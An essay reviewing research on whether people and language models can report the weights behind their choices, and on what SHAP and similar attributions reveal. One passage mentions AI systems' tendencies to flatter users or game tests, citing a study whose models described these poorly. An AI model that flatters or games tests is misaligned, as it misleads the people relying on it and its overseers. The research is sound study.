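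One of Hoffman's own cases is open to both readings. A psychologist who judged people's sociability from eight personality scores gave a long account of his method, in which some scores counted only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model with interactions from this account. It correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgements, while an ordinary weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But Dawes and Corrigan's work suggests that a weighted sum would do well here even if the psychologist's account was largely true. Weighted sums also didn't fit everyone equally well. For one person judging intelligence, about 18% of the variation remained unexplained even after Hoffman allowed for the person's inconsistency.

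The weights can also mislead when cues are correlated. In Hoffman's example, someone's judgements correlate 0.4 with one cue and 0 with another, and the two cues correlate 0.71 with each other. Regression gives the cues weights of 0.8 and −0.57. The second cue seems to count heavily against a case, but Hoffman notes that it would get the same weight even if the judge had never seen it. Similarly, the conditional version of SHAP can credit an input that a model doesn't use.

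Hoffman's solution was to multiply each weight by that cue's correlation with the judgements, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. In this example the first cue gets 1 and the second gets 0. He had in effect turned slopes into shares, more than half a century before machine-learning researchers did the same for neural networks. (He also asked people to estimate their own weights, and some did this much more accurately than others.)

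### The sugar factory

Policy capturing deals with judgements about separate cases, but much of what people know intuitively is how to control something that keeps changing. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) compared how well people could control simulated systems with how well they could answer questions about them.

The best known of these systems is a sugar factory. On each turn the player chooses a workforce from 1 to 12, in hundreds of workers, and tries to get production to 9, in thousands of tons. The computer works out production by this rule:

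output = 2 × workforce − previous output

It also keeps the output between 1 and 12, and on about two-thirds of turns it moves the result up or down by one at random.

Suppose the previous output was 4 and the player keeps the workforce at 6. Ignoring the random part, the next output is 12 − 4 = 8, and the one after that is 12 − 8 = 4. Production keeps alternating between 8 and 4 while the workforce stays at 6. A player who knew only that each extra unit of workforce adds 2 to the output would expect a steady workforce to produce a steady output. Her weight for the workforce would be correct, but she would also need to know that the previous output has a weight of −1.

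Apart from the limits at 1 and 12, this rule is a weighted sum with no interactions. It is confusing because each output becomes an input to the next turn. Yet a player can control it simply by choosing a workforce halfway between the last output and the target, such as 6 to get from 4 to 8. She might pick up this habit without being able to say what it is or why it works, and a researcher could then recover its weights from her choices.

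Berry and Broadbent's results seem to fit that picture. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also had to think aloud while they worked. Thinking aloud had no effect without instruction. The people who controlled the systems best tended to give worse answers. Some psychologists took this as a sign that there are two separate kinds of learning, one deliberate and easy to put into words and the other unconscious, and that the two might interfere with each other.

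Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offer a more ordinary explanation of why good players gave worse answers. They describe the factory as a table with 12 rows for the previous output, 12 columns for the workforce, and the next output in each of the 144 cells. A player who reaches the target quickly and stays there keeps seeing the same few cells, while a bad player sees many different ones. The questions covered the whole table, so the bad player had seen more of the answers.

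Buchner and colleagues tested this on 38 students, who played two rounds of 30 turns each. In the second round, students who saw more of the table spent fewer turns on target (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between turns on target and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily have been chance. Buchner and colleagues thought it was weak because students who had learned almost nothing would do badly at both tasks, and those who had learned almost everything would do well at both. When a statistical analysis separated out ten such students, the correlation among the other 28 was −0.73. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis used the same two scores to divide the students. But the analysis didn't use how much of the table each student had seen, and among the 28 that measure also correlated much more strongly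 with both scores than among all 38, in the predicted directions.

A second experiment only partly supported them. Students who had the same target throughout showed a similar pattern to the first group. Students whose target changed every round gave worse answers, even though they saw more of the table (about 40 different cells compared with 31) and should therefore have given better ones.

Seeing few cells can therefore explain at least some of the poor answers by good players. It doesn't directly explain why instruction improved people's answers but not their control of the factory, or why practice improved their control but not their answers. Two years after the reinterpretation, Dienes and Berry (1997) still held that people can learn to control such systems without being able to freely describe how to make the decisions.

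Buchner and colleagues' table also suggests how a player could control the factory without weighing cues. She could remember what happened the last time production was at 4 and she chose a workforce of 6. Buchner and colleagues think that some players also use simple rules of thumb. But a player who relied on memory would be a little like the clerk with the notebook of dial readings, except that she would remember only the settings she had visited.

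### When to trust an intuition

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and other experts whose intuitions served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where their views differed and found that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which something about a situation brings back what a person has learned from similar ones. An experienced fire commander may recognise the kind of fire he is facing and think of a workable response without comparing alternatives.

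Kahneman and Klein trust such intuitions under two conditions. The cues must have a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn that relationship through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

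People learn to control the sugar factory, which is fairly regular and gives immediate feedback. A clinician reading a questionnaire profile has only weak cues and may never find out whether her judgement was right. When cues are weak, a formula has the advantage of using them the same way every time, and this consistency was much of the advantage Goldberg's weighted sums had over his clinicians' own judgements.

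However, feedback on outcomes may not be enough. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcomes of their judgements improved their performance, but telling them how the cues were related to the outcomes helped them match their judgements to the task. The learning experiments they reviewed lasted about 100 trials on average, so we can't infer much from them about what a cook or a nurse can learn in ten years.

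Feedback can also reinforce a mistake. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his predictions kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

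## Can people and language models report the weights they use?

Policy capturing needs dozens of judgements to estimate weights that the judge could perhaps have reported in a minute. People also have practical reasons to know their own weights. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, imagine a customer who tells a car salesman that she mainly wants to drive off-road, when fuel economy matters most to her, so she ends up with a Jeep and spends $100 a week on petrol.

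Early research suggested that such mistakes were common. Psychologists asked people to make a series of judgements and state how heavily they had weighted each cue, then compared the stated weights with weights estimated by regression. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed this work in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* and found that people tended to overstate how much weight they gave minor cues. They believed they were using many cues, but a few explained most of their judgements.

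### Stockings and job applicants

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

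Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer questions about what influenced them from general ideas about what causes what. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Even if his answer is correct, a stranger could have given the same one.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by comparing participants with observers. Women read a file on a job applicant in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

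For intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects, but the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has only a general description of the situation.

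That standard is sensible, but the experiment is weaker than its correlations suggest. Each correlation compares group averages for just five details. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody could estimate any individual woman's weights. Critics also objected to the statistics, and one reanalysis of the data found evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate.

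### A hundred choices each

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measured each person's accuracy separately. Across five studies, 723 participants made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed on nine attributes. For homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards. The choosers then rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

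The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices to find the weights that person had actually used. One model was the full weighted sum, and the others used one or more of three shortcuts: considering only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute considered, or noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. The full weighted sum was the best fit for only 40% of people. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used it, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

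The table gives the average correlation between each person's reported and fitted weights and the percentage of people who correctly identified their method. The two studies of homes differ in whether everyone saw the same set of choices.

| | Homes, same choices | Homes, different choices | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choosers | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Excluding people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
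| Correct about the whole method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row excludes people who used a single attribute, because someone who chose by size alone could get a perfect correlation just by naming size. These people made up about half of those choosing homes and 15% of those choosing films, but leaving them out hardly changes the results. People's reports also remained accurate when the researchers dropped the attributes that people said they had ignored.

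These results surprised the experts. Morris and colleagues described the task involving homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

People did less well at identifying their method. Most got at least one shortcut wrong, although they did better than guessing, which would have given the right combination about one time in six. The experts predicted, on average, that 36% would identify the right combination, which was almost exactly right.

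Each observer saw all of one chooser's decisions and earned a bonus for reporting that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The choosers had no bonus, but their averages were still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers passed a harder test than Nisbett and Wilson's, since these observers had seen every choice.

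The choosers may have been introspecting, but they might instead have relied on memories of other homes they had hated, or on theories about themselves that no stranger would share. Morris and colleagues doubt these alternatives, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. But the observers' lower scores partly reflect how hard it is to do a regression in one's head, since the hundred choices contained enough information for a computer to find the fitted weights. The choosers evidently had a source of information besides the choices, which may or may not have been observation of their own weighing as it happened.

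Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who described themselves as more introspective were not reliably more accurate, so a cook's confidence that she knows what she pays attention to is probably weak evidence that she does.

These results conflict less with the stocking study than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real influences were noticeable and plausible, and every attribute in the tables of homes was both. Morris and colleagues also shuffled which home appeared first, and they asked only about the nine attributes. A participant could therefore have reported exactly how much she cared about kitchens without knowing that she also tended to pick the home on the right.

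### Giving a model random preferences

Researchers can give a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, new preferences and see whether it notices them, which they can't do with a person. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples included 50 choices per character but never the weights.

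Both models learned the preferences well. Weights fitted to their new choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. The researchers then asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, in separate conversations where it couldn't see its earlier choices. The reported weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the models were using. Reports from the same models before the training had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights, so common sense doesn't explain the trained models' accuracy.

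Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for choices by new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

These correlations are easier to reach than they look, because a weight can be negative. Suppose a model's reports were always either 100 or −100, with the right sign for each preference. If the true weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, the reports would have a correlation of 0.87 with them. Even with one sign in five wrong, the correlation would be 0.52. GPT-4o's reports may well have captured more than the signs, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this. Dawes thought that human experts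 were in a similar position, knowing whether each cue should raise or lower a prediction but not how much weight to give it.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to make certain choices might, as a side effect, train it to describe those choices correctly.

### Newer models

*Worth the Weight* compared language models with 436 people on a task developed by Cash and Oppenheimer, in which participants choose between homes with six attributes and then report how much weight they gave each attribute. GPT-4o's reports were less accurate than people's. Reports from three newer models, ChatGPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people's.

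In this task, the models used the preferences they already had. A model could therefore do well if its choices and its reports both followed common opinion about what matters in a home, even if the reports had no connection to how it chose. Plunkett guarded against this by using random weights.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a larger gap between the choices models made and the reasons they gave. They tested four fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini, on choices such as which of two drugs would be better for patients over five years. Each drug had a low, medium or high rating for each of four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. A weighted sum fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. But the attribute the model named as most important contributed most to the fitted sum only 61% of the time.

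Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were nearly equal (42% of cases) than when they were furthest apart (11%). When the fitted weights and the model's explanation pointed to different attributes, Freedman and Toni removed each attribute from the description in turn to test which mattered more. Across 314 such cases, removing the attribute identified by the fitted weights changed the model's choice 59% of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36% of the time. So the fitted weights were usually a better guide to the choice than the model's own explanation, though the attribute the model named often mattered too.

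Models seem to do much worse when the questions are broad. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers to abstract questions about their own tendencies, such as flattering users or gaming tests, scored an average of 0.04 for agreement with their measured behaviour. When a model received a record of its past behaviour, its predictions about itself scored 0.19, but an outside analyst with the same record scored 0.28. Because the analyst did better, the model's predictions are not evidence of self-awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's standard.

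### Right for the wrong reason

A report can be accurate even if the process that produced it had nothing to do with the choice. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau call a system that gives such reports a "correct confabulator" in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They repeated the experiment with random preferences on Qwen3, a family of models whose internals anyone can examine.

Partway through training, the largest model's choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the weights it was using. After three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although none of the training examples involved reporting weights. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not become accurate. Similarly, Berry and Broadbent had found that practice at controlling a system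 didn't help people answer questions about it.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed training's changes from some layers at a time, and found that the accurate version of the model depended on preferences stored five or six layers earlier than in the inaccurate version. They suspect that a preference has to be available early enough for the parts of the model that put information into words to use it. In support of this, when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a medium-sized model that normally reported badly, its reports became much more accurate.

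They then used attribution to check whether the same parts of a model contributed to both its reports and its choices. They built 32 pairs of models that all chose well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. Using a version of Integrated Gradients, they scored each newly trained part's contribution to choosing and its contribution to reporting. The two patterns of scores were more similar in accurate reporters, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.08 in inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

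Such scores only estimate the effect of removing a part, so Atkinson and colleagues also tested it directly. They switched on only the parts that scored highest for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their behaviour.

This is better evidence of a link between choice and report than accuracy alone, and nobody can yet run the same test on a person choosing a home. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so the test can't establish whether any individual model's reports are linked to its choices. A model that reports accurately but scores low might be confabulating and happen to be right, or the test might have failed to detect the link.

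In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about themselves. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked the model whether and how its answer would change without the hint. Before this training, Qwen3 was completely right only 9% of the time and rarely predicted any change. After training on examples of what happened when hints were removed, it was right 83% of the time. Another model, Llama, reached 58% when trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3.

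Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. The hint results have a simpler explanation. Qwen3 could predict its answer by ignoring the hint and answering the question again, since its own answer is a better guide than Llama's. It could do this without any insight into why it gives that answer. Another result is harder to explain this way. When the researchers replaced some of the activity inside the network with activity from a different sentence, Qwen3 again predicted the effect better than Llama did, by 64% to 54%.

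The access isn't strictly private, though. When asked to describe what a pattern of activity inside one Llama model represented, a closely related Llama model did as well as the original. The advantage seems to come from having similar internal workings.

### What an accurate report leaves out

Nearly all of these studies judge a report by comparing it with fitted weights, which can be wrong or incomplete. The earlier example of someone who judges settings of the three dials by multiplying the first two shows both problems. If the dials range from 0 to 1, she could report three equal weights, match the fitted ones and count as accurate without mentioning that she multiplies. If the dials range from −1 to 1, the fitted weights for dials 1 and 2 will be about zero. If she then correctly reports that both matter a great deal, the researcher will mark her wrong.

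Morris and colleagues' models assume that attributes don't interact and that people use the same weights throughout. Their further analyses suggested that people's choices didn't strongly violate these assumptions. They also argue that errors in the models add noise, which would make people look less accurate than they are. That is true of random errors, but the first dial example shows that a model can also make people look more accurate than they are if it leaves out the same thing they do.

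The fitted weights can also be too noisy to check people's reports against. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied what people reward in responses from AI systems. When the researchers split each person's data in half, the reasons people gave were fairly consistent between the halves, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. In simulations based on the fitted results, the corresponding correlations for individual weights never exceeded 0.044. If two halves of someone's choices give almost unrelated weights, no report can match both. Morris and colleagues asked for 100 choices per person because their simulations showed they needed about that many.

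The experiments with random preferences have a firmer standard for checking reports, because the researchers wrote the rule behind the training examples and know it is a weighted sum. They still don't know how the model carries out that rule. Hoffman's warning therefore applies to reports as well as formulas, because a report can give the correct weights without explaining the process.

Before showing people the rating scales, Morris and colleagues asked them to describe in their own words how they had chosen, but their article doesn't analyse the answers. Someone might have written that she cared about kitchen size only if the home was far from restaurants, an interaction the rating scales couldn't record.

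## Do attributions say what would happen if an input changed?

Put the three-dial machine next to a second machine, which shows

½·(x1 + x2 + x3)

With every dial at 1, both machines show 1½. With a baseline of zero, SHAP gives each dial ½ on both machines. But turning dial 1 back to zero lowers the first display by 1 and the second by only ½. If dials 1 and 2 are instead turned to −1, with dial 3 still at 1, the first machine shows 1½ and the second shows −½. Neither difference could have been predicted from the attributions, because they are identical for the two machines.

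Completeness does let her answer one what-if question. The shares add up to the output minus the baseline output, so if every dial goes back to zero, each display falls by 1½. People rarely want to know that. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who reads SHAP scores as a guide to how a patient would fare if someone acted on the highlighted feature. The doctor is asking about changing one input and leaving the rest alone. Sarpong and Commey call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

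An attribution can give the wrong direction for a change as well as the wrong size. A cake with the usual amount of sugar is much better than one with none, so sugar gets a large positive share against a sugarless baseline, but doubling the sugar would spoil the cake. Similarly, a dial set to x might add 3x − 2x² to a display. It adds 1 at x = 1 and nothing at x = 0, so its share is positive against a baseline of zero. But the amount it adds peaks at x = ¾, so turning the dial down a little from 1 makes the display go up.

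### Two models, one attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a very large class of models has this problem under any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. If the baseline is a spread of inputs, completeness uses the average output over them. The proof needs linearity only for models that add up a separate function of each input, where it means that each input's score depends only on that input's function. Together, the two properties make the score equal to the function's value for this case minus its average over the baseline. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties, but the proof doesn't settle whether the conditional version of SHAP has the same problem.

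Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses. For instance, turning dial 1 down slightly might lower the display, or it might raise it. The user looks at the attribution, applies any rule she likes and picks one. Her true positive rate is how often she picks the first hypothesis when it is true, and her true negative rate is how often she rejects it when it is false. Both rates are for whichever model is hardest for her rule. Someone who ignores the attribution and picks the first hypothesis at random 70% of the time has rates of 0.7 and 0.3. The theorem states that for every rule based on the attribution,

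true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than picking at random.

This requires two assumptions. The models must be flexible enough to combine any given behaviour near the case at hand with different behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks easily are. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

The proof relies on those distant adjustments. Here are two functions a machine might apply to dial 1 before adding the result to the display. Each function follows straight lines between its points.

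| Position of dial 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second function | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both functions are 0.5 higher at 1 than at 0, so dial 1 scores ½ on either machine. But turning the dial from 1 to 0.9 lowers the first display by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. We can also change the score without changing the function between 0.8 and 1. If the first function were 10 at 0 instead of 0, dial 1 would score −9.5, and the machine would respond to small turns exactly as before. By doing this for every dial, we can combine any list of scores with any response to small turns.

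If two models have the same attribution, a rule based only on the attribution must pick the first hypothesis equally often for both. If it picks that hypothesis 70% of the time when it is true, it also picks it 70% of the time when it is false.

The example also shows why the baseline matters. With a baseline of 0.9, dial 1 would score 0.1 on the first machine and −0.1 on the second, so the user could tell them apart. Many baselines are spread over a whole population, and then only the outputs for people outside the neighbourhood can be adjusted. If those people are 1% of the population, shifting the average output by 0.1 means shifting their outputs by 10, which is impossible for a model that outputs probabilities. Comparing an applicant with people much like her therefore leaves less room for this kind of failure.

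The theorem limits how much a user can infer from attribution scores. It applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients because they meet both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey therefore aren't quite right to summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### How often does it happen?

A worst-case theorem guarantees only that troublesome models exist. A bank's actual model might not be one of them.

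Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at an average case, using simple polynomials with random coefficients rather than functions designed to fool an attribution method. When the baseline averages zero, the attribution's sign gives the wrong direction of change at least 28% of the time. A coin flip would be wrong half the time, so the sign may still be useful here.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, took 20 examples, and tested whether attributions could be used to tell how a network behaved when an input moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. The results are given as curves showing the trade-off between two error rates, with no single score per method, so it is hard to say how far short the methods typically fall. Still, these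 were ordinary trained networks, which makes it harder to dismiss the theorem as applying only to unusual ones.

### Nudging the model, or just asking it

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because it isn't complete. For small enough changes, the gradient gives the right direction, since it is the effect of a very small change. But it is hard to know how small the change must be.

For the dial that adds 3x − 2x², the gradient at x = 1 is −1, which correctly indicates that turning the dial down will at first raise the display. The display rises until x = ¾, then falls, and is back where it started at x = ½. The gradient therefore gives the right direction of change only for decreases smaller than ½. In a network with sharp bends, that range could be a thousand times smaller, and the gradient alone wouldn't reveal it.

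Günther and colleagues found that a gradient tells the user nothing reliable about any other case unless she also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. It isn't enough to know that the model has a gradient everywhere, or even that its slope never exceeds some limit, because a model can follow a straight line overall and still have tiny wiggles that make the slope at any one point arbitrary.

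The obvious alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question, then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. Turning dial 1 once is enough to distinguish the two machines at the start of this section. SHAP often needs thousands of model runs to produce its scores, so testing one change directly can take much less computation.

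More model evaluations are needed when the question covers a whole neighbourhood, where the other inputs may change too. Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee for direct queries requires about 20,000 evaluations for a model with ten inputs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. That makes it infeasible for a photograph with thousands of pixels, unless someone can narrow the question.

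### Reasons that don't help

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders in the United States to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, partly so that they can work out how to get a loan next time. Many lenders give the inputs ranked highest by SHAP or LIME as the reasons. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether changing those inputs would help applicants get a loan.

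They propose scoring each input by the fraction of possible changes to that input alone that would reverse the decision. In one of their examples, the model rejects a 24-year-old applicant who has three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or with none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores ⅔. Adding a guarantor would always reverse the decision, so that input scores 1. She can't change her age, so it scores 0. Calculating these scores doesn't require an attribution method, because they all come from running the model on cases the applicant could reach.

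For each refused applicant in three public lending datasets, the study listed the four inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The table shows results for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum, as percentages of all refused applicants. The first column gives the percentage who could have got the loan by changing just one input, and the other columns give the percentage whose list included at least one such input.

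| Dataset | One change was enough | SHAP list | SHAP list, changeable inputs only | LIME list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 41.0 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 7.3 |
| german | 74.2 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 8.3 |
| givemecredit | 72.4 | 53.2 | 66.9 | 34.5 |

On the heloc data, 77.3% of SHAP lists were no use to someone who could change only one input. Some of these failures would have occurred with any list. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* reports that 36.8% of refused applicants would have had to change two or more inputs at once, and another 22.2% would have been refused whatever they did. Among the 41.0% whom a good list could have helped, SHAP lists included a helpful input for more than half, and LIME lists for fewer than one in five. On the german data, no SHAP list included a helpful input.

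The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because it relies on hidden nonlinearities and a weighted sum has none. SHAP picked inputs that the applicants couldn't change, or couldn't change enough. Leaving out the unchangeable inputs helped, but many lists were still useless. Even someone with perfectly accurate weights would need to know how far the applicant was from approval and which changes she could make.

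Responsiveness scores have limits too. They don't show which changes would work, so an applicant who learns that her number of loans scores ⅔ might pay off two of them and end up with the one number that doesn't get her approved. The scores also describe only how the model responds, and it might approve her after a change that makes her no more likely to repay.

### What the user already knows

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and can't rule out any model in a very large class. Most users know a little more. Someone who knows she has one of the two machines from the start of this section can tell which one it is from a second attribution. With dials 1 and 3 set to 1 and dial 2 set to 0, SHAP gives dial 1 a score of 0 on the first machine and ½ on the second.

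Günther and colleagues built a theory around this background knowledge. The user starts with every model she considers possible and keeps those that give the output she has seen. She then rules out the ones that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is *uninformative* if the remaining models can still produce every pattern of outputs on new cases that was possible before she used the explanation.

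By this definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and gives a fixed output at the end of each branch. An applicant's SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with hers, such as an income of precisely 40,000. A deep enough tree can put any new case on a tiny branch that contains none of those cases, so it can assign the new case any output without changing her scores.

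If the user knows that the tree has at most three levels of questions, they know it has at most eight branches. A tree that small can't both fit a long list of new cases and reproduce the scores, so the scores rule out some possibilities.

SHAP remains uninformative for deep trees even when the model just adds up a separate function of each input, although its scores are then exactly right about what each input contributed. An applicant can learn from a score how much her income of 40,000 contributed to the prediction, but she can't infer anything about an income of 41,000, because the function could jump in between. Seeing other applicants' scores doesn't help either, because the negative result holds for any finite number of explanations.

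These results also suggest an easy improvement. A bank could publish a limit on the depth of its tree along with the scores, and an applicant could then draw some conclusions from them. She might not learn much, though, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even one pattern of outputs. Günther and colleagues consider this necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

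The theory's standard is also extreme, because it calls an explanation *uninformative* unless it lets the user rule out some models with complete certainty. Suppose she thinks it very unlikely that the output of a bank's model jumps around between incomes of 40,000 and 41,000. Then SHAP scores may reasonably change what she expects, even though they rule out no models. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of reasoning to future work. This seems to me the most important gap in the theory, because people normally learn from examples this way.

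The same standard applies to direct queries. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that someone just like her, but with 5,000 more in savings, would have got the loan. She now knows the answer for that one case, but if the model could be arbitrarily complicated, she can't tell whether 6,000 more would also be enough. If the bank can guarantee that this is the *closest* case with a different outcome, she also knows that every case closer to her own would be refused. In practice, the software searches for a nearby case but doesn't guarantee that it is the closest.

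### Acting on a score of zero

Scientists who use SHAP often average the sizes of each input's scores over a dataset, then drop the inputs with the smallest averages. This also assumes that changing those inputs would make almost no difference.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that the claim can be false even when every score is exactly zero. Their example uses data arranged in a ring, but a machine with two dials is enough. Suppose its records contain four equally common settings of the dials (x1, x2): (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The machine shows x1 when x2 is 0, and −7·x1 when x2 is 1.

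In all four records, the display equals the position of dial 1, but the marginal version of SHAP gives dial 1 a score of zero each time. At the setting (1, 0), if we add dial 1 first, SHAP fills in dial 2 from the records, where it is at 0 three-quarters of the time. The expected display then goes from the average of 0 to ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−7) = −1. If we add dial 1 second, the expected display goes from 0 to 1. The two credits, −1 and 1, average to 0, so dial 2 gets all the credit.

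The trick depends on the setting (1, 1), which SHAP uses in its calculation even though it never occurs in the records. A lender could in principle use a similar trick to hide a forbidden input.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that combinations like (1, 1) appear, where dial 1 scores −4. They proved that if an input scores zero on every combination that shuffling could produce, the model's output doesn't depend on that input for any of those combinations. A small average score likewise limits how much removing the input can change the output. The guarantee also holds for the usual shortcut for calculating SHAP values, even if its results are far from the true values.

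So a user can trust SHAP, calculated in this way, to identify inputs that hardly matter, a task sensitivity analysts call factor fixing. But when a score is large, the result does not help users determine the direction or size of the effect.

### Are rough explanations good enough?

Some people who use these methods every day think the critics set the wrong standard. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls it "explainability perfectionism" to reject a method because it misleads people in some scenarios. The post compares explanation methods to toasters, which sometimes give people electric shocks but do more good than harm overall, so we keep them. It admits that nobody can really show that explanation methods do more good than harm, because that would take a representative sample of everything people use them for.

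Its more technical argument is that SHAP gives sensible results on models we already understand. If a model adds up a separate effect for each input, plotting an input's SHAP scores against its values across many cases reproduces that effect as a curve, and anyone can read off the slope. This is a fair point, because SHAP users usually look at many attributions. Reading the slope this way assumes that the curve is reasonably smooth between the points, which is the sort of background knowledge that Günther and colleagues say a user needs.

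Mindful Modeler concedes that interactions make the plots "a bit tricky" to interpret. On the three-dial machine with a baseline of zero, dial 1's score is ½·x1·x2. The plot would fan out, sloping up where dial 2 is positive and down where it is negative, so an alert reader would realise that something else was involved. But every slope would be half the true one, because the other half of each change goes into dial 2's score.

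*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) offers a different defence, aimed at science. A biologist who trains a model on patients' data usually does so to understand the disease. She can treat an attribution as a suggestion about what to investigate and then test it in the laboratory. Oh cites the theorem in support of his view that scientists should choose a method for a specific task and validate it.

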